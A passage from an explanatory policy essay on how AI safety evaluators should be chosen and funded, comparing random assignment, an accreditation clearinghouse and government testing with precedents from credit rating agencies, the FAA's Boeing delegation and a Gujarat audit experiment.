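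The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. A bill that assigned evaluators but let developers negotiate their fees would copy only part of the experiment's design. Repeating the measurements would also be harder for AI. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two competent, honest teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

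The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit AI evaluators and help fund them. The paper criticizes the fact that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by AI companies or by vendors they select.

Industries that choose their own examiners tend to defend that right. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and many grades proved far too high. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken of Minnesota that would have had a board assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. Congress replaced the amendment with a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

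The government could also do the testing itself. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would assign it to the Energy Department, and Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework also looks to a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Federal testers do not need to win clients, but they may still want a job at the company they are testing. A regulator can also return too much of the work to the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, lets some of Boeing's employees check aircraft on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure, according to a House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people.

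Government control makes evaluators less dependent on the companies but more exposed to pressure from the White House. An official whom the President can dismiss could send a lenient evaluator to a friend's company and a harsh one to a critic's. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would prevent this if the pool were large enough and the law fixed the method. With only two or three qualified evaluators, whoever decided which of them kept a licence could still control the result.
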